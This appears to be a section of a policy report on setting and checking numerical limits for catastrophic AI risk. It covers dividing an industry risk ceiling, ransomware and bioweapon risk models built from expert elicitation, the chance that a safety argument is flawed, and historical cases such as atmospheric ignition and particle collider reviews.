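If a government sets a limit on total risk from the AI industry, it then has to divide that total into smaller limits, as the British authority did for Concorde.

Imagine a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for any AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people. (The figure is only for illustration.) The government might divide it like this:

1. It reserves half for hazards that nobody has identified, leaving 1 in 20,000.
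2. It divides the rest equally among five companies, giving each 1 in 100,000.
3. Each company divides its share among four known hazards: biological misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control and other misuse. Each hazard gets 1 in 400,000.
4. Each company has two models in service, so each model gets 1 in 800,000 for each hazard.

The developer with the biology results would then have to show that its model's chance of causing a biological catastrophe was below 1 in 800,000 a year. That is a severe test for one hazard of one model, even though the ceiling for the whole industry sounded modest.

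The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So if each listed hazard stays within its share, the listed hazards together stay within the total.

Independence matters much more when a developer estimates an individual share. It might assume that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past its input filter and the same chance of getting past its output filter, and multiply them to get 1 in a million. If one trick defeats both filters, the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for such common causes of failure, including shared design errors, maintenance mistakes and outside events such as fire. AI safeguards may be especially prone to failing together if developers train several filters on similar data.

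The list also has to include hazards that come from using models together. For example, an attacker could use one model to find a weakness in a computer system and another to write code to exploit it. If the models come from two companies and each assesses only its own product, neither will count this hazard.

An equal division among companies is simple but hard to defend for long. When a sixth company enters the market, the government must reduce the other shares, refuse the newcomer or let the total rise. It could instead divide the total among companies in proportion to their numbers of users, which favours large companies, or auction the shares, which favours rich ones. Openly downloadable models are a further problem because they may keep using their share for as long as people run them, whereas a company that retires a hosted model frees its share for the next one.

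### A share for hazards nobody has identified

A regulator that divides the whole risk ceiling among the hazards on its list assumes that the list is complete. Any other hazard, however small, would then take the total over the ceiling. The refrigerator makers who adopted CFCs could have set and met strict limits for poisoning and fire while still damaging the ozone layer, a hazard for which nobody had reserved any of the allowed risk.

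The railway regulation applies a milder version of the same idea by capping the combined share of the many small risks that assessors stop analysing. But those assessors have already identified the hazards and judged them small. They can't do this for unidentified hazards, so the regulator can only lower the limits for known hazards and hope that the remaining margin is large enough to cover the others.

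The size of the reserve can be based partly on evidence from past incidents. A regulator could collect reports of serious AI incidents and check whether the developer had listed the route to each one in advance. If 30 incidents in 100 came by a route nobody had listed, a reserve of 10% would look too small. This would still be weak evidence about catastrophes, because smaller incidents may not predict them. A new model with abilities that earlier models lacked probably needs a larger reserve than a minor update, since past lists were made for weaker models.

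The reserve does not reduce the risk from unidentified hazards. If that risk is actually 1 in 1,000 a year, the industry in the example is ten times over its ceiling, even if every company is within its share.

### Proposed ceilings for catastrophic AI risk

Few figures have been published for AI, and much of the discussion is about what form a limit should take rather than how high it should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause "X amount of economic damage" must not rise by more than "Y percentage points". It recommends that such thresholds inform decisions for now but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

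The computer scientist Stuart Russell, commenting on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in December 2025, said he wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He said this was in line with requirements for nuclear reactors.

Nuclear practice is only loosely comparable to AI, so it supports a very low limit better than it supports Russell's particular figure. The US goal for prompt deaths works out to about 1 in 2 million a year for one nearby resident, and US regulators commonly use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. Russell's figure is much stricter than either, and probably should be, because a reactor accident would not threaten humanity as a whole. His figure equals the British line's limit for a million deaths when a = 1, but if loss of control killed everyone, the limit on that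 line would be 1 in 800 billion.

The background method gives a limit close to Russell's. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated from how long humans have survived that the natural risk of human extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the US nuclear goals' share of a thousandth would allow AI to add about 1 in 87 million a year. The match is partly luck, because the share of a twentieth used in minimum endogenous mortality would allow 1 in 1.7 million. Also, 1 in 87,000 is an upper bound, so the natural risk, and any limit based on it, could be far lower.

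Yoshua Bengio, another prominent computer scientist, made a weaker claim that more people could probably accept. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that even a 1% chance of an event as bad as extinction would be unacceptable. This rules out risks of 1% or more but doesn't set an acceptable level, so a developer whose model had a 0.9% chance of causing extinction could not cite it as permission.

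The economist Charles Jones reached far more permissive figures in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) by weighing extinction against economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. Under the standard assumption that people value income logarithmically, the best choice is to run it for about 40 years, with roughly a one in three chance of extinction, because survivors would be about 55 times as rich. If extra income loses value faster than this as people get richer, the acceptable total risk falls to a few percent or zero. It rises again if AI also makes people live much longer.

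Jones was exploring a trade-off, not recommending a one in three chance of extinction. But the calculation illustrates HSE's criticism that criteria based only on costs and benefits set no upper limit on risk. British regulators apply a limit first and weigh costs and benefits only below it. A government that did the same for AI would have to base the limit on something other than the expected benefits, such as a share of a background risk. It could then apply ALARP below the limit, which would still require developers to adopt any further safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

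## Estimating the risk of a frontier AI system

A developer can apply a ceiling on catastrophic risk only if it can estimate how much risk its model adds. Other industries have well-developed methods for this, but Ziosi and colleagues find that few people have applied them to frontier AI. Some of the most detailed attempts concern cyber attacks, which happen often enough to leave some data.

### From a scenario to a number

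An analyst usually starts with a specific scenario (who attacks, whom and how) and splits it into factors that people can estimate separately. For a deliberate attack:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

To find the marginal risk, the analyst estimates the risk without AI, estimates it again with the changes that AI makes to each factor, and takes the difference.

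*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI and other organisations, applies this method to nine kinds of attack. In the example they set out in full, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The inputs without AI are:

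| Input | Best estimate | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds technically | 6.4% | Separate ranges for nine steps |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

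Multiplying the best estimates gives about 128 successful attacks and $100 million of harm a year.

These inputs rely heavily on judgement. To count the groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right kind, that 40% of those target companies of this size, and that 40% of the remainder both copy and encrypt data. A survey suggests that 29% of attackers get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups. For the number of attempts, three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers chose 200.

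The group's chance of success is the product of its chances at each of nine steps. It has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its malicious code, then a 70% chance of gaining wider control of the system, and so on. Errors in these estimates compound, so if each one is 10% too high, the result is about 2.4 times the correct value (1.1⁹ ≈ 2.36).

The researchers checked part of this baseline against reported ransoms. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is only limited reassurance, because the check relies on a guess that about 3,000 people work in the business and covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated harm.

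### What tests measure and what experts judge

Testers can measure which tasks an AI model completes. Murray and colleagues used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. But no benchmark measures how many more criminals will attack, or how much more often they will succeed, once they have a model with a given score. To estimate these effects, the researchers recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they had approached. The experts considered an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and estimated each factor in the ransomware calculation. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Then they discussed their answers and estimated again.

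Even the test scores needed interpretation. The best AI system with detailed BountyBench results had found the flaw in five tasks. The researchers ranked all 47 tasks by difficulty, with help from a language model, and added up the ranks of those five. Based on that total, they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three harder ones.

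A trial that compares people with and without AI comes closer to measuring what an analyst needs to know. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with the internet alone. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale, but neither difference was statistically significant. To estimate risk from these results, an analyst would still have to judge how a more accurate written answer changes the chance of a successful attack, and how many people would attempt one.

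Murray and colleagues want more such trials but note that they are expensive and sometimes impossible. Researchers could not, for example, recruit a state's best hackers to spy on a weapons manufacturer with and without AI. Trials can also test only existing AI systems, whereas experts can estimate the effect of a more capable one.

An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), argues that the first risk estimates for some AI hazards have to rely heavily on expert judgement because those hazards have no close precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement for power plants. This comparison makes the AI estimates seem somewhat better founded than they are, because nuclear experts can draw on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, and use judgement mainly to fill the gaps.

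### How far the estimates spread

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about the probability of success at each step. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

A few experts doubted that AI would bring many new groups into ransomware, because a newcomer's main obstacle is gaining the trust of an established gang. LockBit, for example, required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can find. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

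The experts' own ranges also did not reliably show whose guesses to trust. One might expect experts to give wider ranges when their guesses are far from everyone else's. The correlation between range width and that distance averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, perhaps after overlooking the baseline.

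Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the roles of five specialists. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

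The researchers' full set of published figures for the ransomware scenario is based on the language model's estimates. With the best AI of autumn 2025, yearly harm ranged from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. With an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task, it ranged from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges mostly overlap. The human experts' estimates had an even longer upper tail.

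The AI of 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The two decreases are probably not real. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow, symmetrical ranges it gave. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, and removing such a tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The way an estimator describes uncertainty can therefore determine whether AI appears to increase the risk.

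Better tests of AI systems would not remove most of this uncertainty. All four factors contributed similarly to it, and two of them, the number of attackers and the number of attempts, depend largely on criminals' decisions.

Nobody has objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, so the researchers could not check the effect of AI as they had checked the baseline. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The calculations assume that attackers have full access to an AI's abilities and that defenders do not adapt, which probably inflates the estimates, but they also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers them.

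Individual incidents allow a rough comparison with the ransomware baseline, in which a skilled group of ten makes about 17 attempts a month and most fail. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. One case does not show what is typical, and this criminal stole data without encrypting it, which is easier. But it suggests that the baseline's figure for attempts could soon be out of date.

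### More scenarios and new evidence

Estimates for nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from an AI system, and a developer also needs a way to find unlisted scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, addresses this with a method from the nuclear and aviation industries. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts trace the paths from a hazard to possible harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. Wisakanto and colleagues think the method needs changes for AI because AI systems adapt to new contexts, are hard to interpret, and may cause harm that spreads through society well beyond a technical failure.

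In this method, assessors start with aspects of the system, such as its abilities, knowledge and tools, and trace paths forward to possible harms. They also work backward from harms to the aspects that could cause them. Shared reference scales help assessors mean the same thing by a given likelihood or severity. A developer that worked this way would probably miss fewer scenarios. It would still have to choose a likelihood for events that have never happened, because the scales don't provide evidence of how likely those events are.

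Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities linked to it. In an invented example, 2% of recipients fall for an ordinary phishing email and 4% fall for one that an AI has personalised. If 30% of phishing emails are personalised, the overall rate is 2.6%. If a new survey shows that the share has risen to 60%, the analyst changes only that number and the overall rate becomes 3.2%. The network can also represent a common cause, such as a trick that defeats two safeguards at once.

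Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing and do not propose a single definitive limit. Phishing suits the method well because new evidence arrives every day, whereas evidence about catastrophes arrives very slowly.

### A mass-casualty attack, with invented inputs

Suppose the developer with the worrying biology results tries to estimate the risk of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Every input in this example is invented.

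Without the model, ten groups want to carry out such an attack, and each tries once a decade, so there is one attempt a year on average. An attempt has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan, then a 20% chance of obtaining the materials unnoticed, then a 20% chance of successful production, and then a 50% chance of an effective release. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of success per attempt, so the baseline risk is 1 in 100 a year.

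The developer's tests suggest that the model helps only with production, and the developer's experts think it would raise the chance of success at that step from 20% to 21%. The total risk would rise in proportion, by 5%, from 1% to 1.05% a year. The model would therefore add a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year.

The model increases the risk by 5%, so a developer that allowed a marginal increase of 10% would release it. But the British line for societal risk, extended to 10,000 deaths, allows a frequency of only 1 in a million a year, and the model adds 500 times that. Extending the line from industrial sites to terrorism is questionable, but the model would exceed even a much less strict limit. The two tests give different results because the baseline risk is already 10,000 times the limit.

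### The railway test

Under point 2.5.12 of the railway regulation, an estimate is usable only if small changes in the assumptions do not lead to significantly different safety requirements. The table below applies this test to the example. The last column gives the share of the model's dangerous help that safeguards would have to block to reduce the added risk to 1 in a million a year, assuming that the risk falls in proportion to the help blocked.

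| Assumptions | Added risk per year | Multiple of the limit | Help to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt a year, production chance rises to 21% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 99.8% |
| One attempt a year, production chance rises to 20.2% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| One attempt a year, production chance rises to 30% | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 99.98% |
| One attempt a century, production chance rises to 21% | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 80% |
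| One attempt a century, production chance rises to 20.2% | 1 in a million | 1 | None |

Replacing 21% with 20.2% lets the safeguards leak five times as much. The estimate is this sensitive because the added risk depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either is large compared with that difference.

Trials on people cannot show whether the added risk is within the limit. Researchers would need more than 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21% at the usual level of statistical significance. If a trial with 100 people in each group found no difference, the result would still be compatible with a rise to about 30%, which would put the added risk at 5,000 times the limit.

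Well-informed people could defend an estimate of one attempt a year or one a century, because attempts are rare and the people behind them hide. If the rise to 20.2% is right, the developer needs extremely good safeguards at one attempt a year and none at one a century.

The regulation tests the requirements, however, and these can stay the same even when the risk estimate is uncertain. The added risk varies by a factor of 50 across the first three rows, but in all of them the developer needs safeguards that block at least 99% of the dangerous help. If its best safeguards block only 90%, the decision in all three is to withhold the model or remove the dangerous ability. The estimate passes the test for that decision if the developer can rule out the last two rows, but it fails for choosing between safeguards that block 99% and 99.9%.

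A limit on the percentage increase would be less sensitive to the number of attempts, because the baseline cancels out. With a limit of 10%, the model passes in every row except the one where production rises to 30%. But because this limit ignores the size of the baseline, it would allow the developer to add a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year.

The published cyber estimates are no better for checking whether risk is below a limit. Estimated yearly harm from the ransomware scenario ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so a regulator that set a cap anywhere in that range couldn't tell whether the harm would exceed it. Ransomware should be one of the easier cases to estimate, because successful attacks are common enough to count.

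### Uses for a rough estimate

Murray and colleagues have a good reply to this kind of criticism, which is that when experts publish numbers, others can see exactly where they disagree. That is much harder if everyone calls a risk "moderate". In the invented example, a biologist can dispute the 21% and a counter-terrorism analyst can dispute the number of groups.

A rough estimate can also help a developer choose between safeguards. Suppose one safeguard would block 90% of the model's help with production, while an identity check would keep half of the attackers from using the model. The first safeguard leaves a tenth of the added risk, and the identity check leaves half. The first is better whether attackers try once a year or once a century, because the number of attempts multiplies both remaining risks by the same factor.

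The ranking depends on which steps the model helps with. Suppose four-fifths of the 5% increase came from better planning and the rest from production. Blocking 90% of the production help would then leave an increase of 4.1%, while the identity check would leave 2.5%. Testers can investigate how much the model helps with each step without knowing how many people want to commit mass murder, so this is probably a better use of their time than refining the total. They would have to repeat the work for each kind of attack, since Murray and colleagues found that no single factor drove the increase across their nine scenarios.

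Even the better safeguard can leave an unacceptable risk. With the original inputs, blocking 90% of the production help would still leave an added risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, 50 times the limit.

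## Accepting risk when the probability is unknown

A developer whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 still has to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold its model. The appropriate decision rule depends partly on why the estimates are uncertain.

### What an estimate can get wrong

Parameter uncertainty means that an analyst has the right calculation but doesn't know one of the numbers in it. In the invented biology example, attackers might make one attempt a year or one a century, so the model might add a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year or 1 in 200,000. If the two rates are equally likely, the average added risk is about 1 in 4,000 a year, and nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate. A developer comparing the risk with a limit therefore can't treat the low estimate as cancelling out the high one, for example by settling on 1 in 20,000.

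The calculation may also be wrong because it rests on a mistaken picture of how the harm comes about, a possibility risk analysts call model uncertainty. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected reactions involving one form of lithium in the fuel, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Even the most pessimistic figure in their range was only about half the true yield.

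Finally, the analyst may have missed a hazard. An estimate that covers only the listed hazards can then show that a system exceeds a limit on total risk, but not that it meets the limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may create false confidence because safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks.

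### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

In everyday research, physicists often ignore an idea that has at best a 1% chance of being right. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent warns that this habit is dangerous when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe, since even a one-in-a-million chance of error is then alarmingly high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

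P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but a careful reader thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of disaster, so the total is about a thousand times the figure in the report.

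A smaller figure in the report would barely change the total probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from a particle collider would destroy the Earth. With the same doubts about the argument, the total would still be one in a million. Correcting for these doubts matters much less for ordinary risks, where it might raise an estimate from 10% to 10.001%.

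To show how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of medical journals. It suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory, far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a failure of calculation, the only one of the three that rechecking the arithmetic would have caught. One piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

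### Objections to the formula

When an argument puts the probability of harm at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is likely to raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. In general, though, such doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that one in a million is right raises the average to about one in 10 million.

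The most serious difficulty is estimating the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it is, and their own figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and many flaws are trivial. If "flawed" includes every misprint, the chance of a flaw is high but the chance that it conceals a disaster is tiny. If it includes only errors that overturn the conclusion, a flaw is less likely but much more likely to conceal a disaster. Someone who takes the chance of a flaw from the broad definition and the chance of disaster from the narrow one will greatly exaggerate the risk.

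A critic could try to estimate the missing figure from what the disaster would require. If three independent and far-fetched assumptions must all hold, each with a 1% chance, the disaster has a probability of one in a million even without the safety argument. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in that argument then brings the total back down to one in a billion. But if the physicists are wrong about the theory, they may also be wrong that the assumptions are far-fetched or independent.

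For some AI risks, it is easier to estimate the risk if the safety argument fails. When the argument concerns safeguards, the risk without them is a natural figure to use. In the biology example, the unprotected model adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, and its limit under the illustrative division of an industry ceiling is 1 in 800,000. Suppose the developer argues that its safeguards block practically all of the dangerous help, but there is a 1% chance that they do nothing. The added risk is then about 1 in 200,000 a year, four times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be at least 99.75% sure that the safeguards work, however well they performed in tests. Partial failures would complicate the calculation, but the developer can investigate them by attacking the safeguards.

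A second, independent argument also helps. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments are often less independent than they look. If two safety reports rely on the same tests, a flaw in those tests can undermine both.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the world. No earlier bomb could serve as a reference system. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe calculated whether it could happen. In an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding that the reaction was "just incredibly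 unlikely".

Bethe's confidence rested on theory. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) note in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that, before the first test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the known formal report in 1946. They compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater.

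When they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei would react at almost every close encounter. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst temperature, which was far higher than the bombs of the day could produce in any large volume of air. They still left open a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and they called for further work. Measurements in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed.

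The report's physical criterion was that the air must lose energy faster than it gains it, which could be applied without estimating the probability of ignition. The story that someone did set a probability limit comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) and Nautilus give the limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million. With a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945, the first limit allows up to about 7,000 expected deaths and the second about 800.

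Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him about the number in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up, and he thought it was far too large. Kent believes Compton probably did say it, because Compton seems never to have corrected an article that made him look reckless. Neither Bethe nor Kent thought the number could have come from the physics. So even if Compton had a limit, he had no calculated probability to compare with it.

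### The collider safety reviews

In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, might create "strangelets". These are hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touch, and eventually the whole planet, into the same kind of matter. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

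The Moon provides something like a natural reference system for colliders. Cosmic rays have struck it for 4.5 billion years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can produce, and it has survived. But the match is imperfect because of what would count under the railway rules as a difference in operating conditions. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, whereas a head-on collision between two beams could leave one nearly at rest.

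Because of such differences, the two groups of reviewers had to make assumptions, and their upper bounds varied with those assumptions. One group, led by Wit Busza, eventually gave bounds for a ten-year run that ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. The other, led by Arnon Dar, gave a main bound of 1 in 50 million and called it "safe and stringent".

Kent multiplied these figures by the 6 billion people then alive. A risk at Dar's bound would mean 120 expected deaths, and a risk at Busza's weakest bound would mean 60,000. He doubted that the government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. In the first version of its review, Busza's group had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group removed such remarks and said that it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. By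 then, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version.

The reviewers therefore had no stated criterion. Kent tried to derive one from other policies. British radiation rules aimed to keep the risk from a nuclear waste site below one in a million a year, for accidents that might kill about five people. If the acceptable risk falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the risk of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and below 10⁻²² if future generations count equally. Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent thought this was no better than an industry excusing 10,000 deaths a year because far more people die naturally.

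One objection to Kent's own limits is that no safety argument could ever meet them, because arguments so often contain errors. Kent thought it was too early to give up, since further research could have tightened the RHIC bounds a great deal. He also accepted that strict limits might delay or prevent some experiments, and that people could argue for going ahead because of the benefits. But anyone arguing this way would have to admit that the risk was not negligible.

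In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Mangano made a more layered argument that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was safe. They first argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. If not, black holes produced by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge and so would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that was also wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability or upper limit.

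Ord and colleagues praised the layers but thought they left a gap. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A critic of the formula would consider 0.15% a generous limit for such an exotic disaster, and the physics does not settle which view is right.

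The RHIC case offers some evidence for each side. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an important flaw in the safety case that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

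### Comparing an upper bound with the limit

Decision-makers who have no best estimate of the risk can compare the limit on acceptable risk with the highest risk that the evidence allows. Kent recommends asking whether one would proceed if the risk were exactly at that upper bound. If one would not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough to proceed, although the true risk may be zero.

The rule requires a stated level of confidence. Busza's group based its bounds on a rate of strangelet production at which the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. At the usual 95% confidence, the bounds would have been about three times as high.

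Upper bounds also fall slowly as accident-free years accumulate. If a system runs for n years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on its yearly risk is roughly 3/n. Showing that the yearly risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million years of accident-free operation under constant conditions. The physicists could appeal to billions of years of cosmic rays, but AI developers have no comparable record.

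In the biology example, a small trial that found no effect could not rule out a large one, so the developer would fail this test by a wide margin even if its model were harmless. This gives the developer a reason to run a larger trial, which is an advantage over a rule based on best estimates. But the bound is valid only if the calculation is right and the list of hazards is complete.

### How large a safety margin should be

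A safety margin can allow for some errors that a statistical bound leaves out. The EU Code requires a margin but doesn't specify its size, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit one from their own criteria.

A developer could build the margin from the errors it expects. Suppose it decides that a model is too dangerous for general release if 60% of novices can use it to finish a harmless stand-in for a dangerous protocol. In a trial with 100 people, 45% finish. The developer then considers what could make the true figure higher (the last two numbers are invented):

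| Source of error | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in a trial of 100 people | 10 points |
| Testers in the past failed to draw out a model's full ability | 8 points |
| Users will later connect the model to better tools | 5 points |

The developer should add the margins for poor testing and better tools in full, because both push the true figure upwards. Together they come to 23 points, which brings the figure to 68%, above the limit. Engineers often combine independent random errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. That would give a margin of only 14 points and let the model pass at 59%, but it suits errors that are as likely to fall on one side as the other and so partly cancel out.

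The developer should base the allowance for poor testing on how far its past results fell short. After each release, it can compare its own result with the best result anyone later gets from the same model. If outsiders have exceeded its results by 8 points on average and 20 points at worst, an allowance of 8 points will be too small about half the time, assuming the shortfalls are spread fairly symmetrically around the average. The allowance for better tools should grow with the time until the next assessment, since a margin that is enough for three months may not be enough for a year.

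A safety margin for a probability is more naturally a factor to divide by than an amount to subtract. If experts disagree by a factor of 100 about how often attackers will try, a developer using the lower figure would need a margin of at least 100, which lowers a limit of one in a million to one in 100 million or less.

Castle Bravo shows the weakness of any safety margin based on known errors. A limit of 1.5 times the highest predicted yield would have seemed prudent, but the actual yield exceeded it. There is also a problem if every specialist quietly adds a margin, because nobody can then tell how cautious the final figure is. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* does better in this respect because it states each pessimistic assumption, so anyone can check what would happen without it.

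### The worst case and the precautionary principle

Some decision rules need no probabilities. Under minimax, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton came close to this rule when he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But he can't have followed it strictly if he would also have gone ahead at odds below a few in a million.

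The following table gives invented values for the developer's options. Positive numbers are benefits and negative numbers are losses.

| Option | The model helps attackers little | It helps, but safeguards hold | It helps, and safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 5 | −1,000 |
| Release to vetted customers | 6 | 5 | −8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax favours withholding the model even if the safeguards are almost certain to hold. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed this kind of rule could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Minimax also gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. If the model might help develop a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic, withholding it could also end in mass death.

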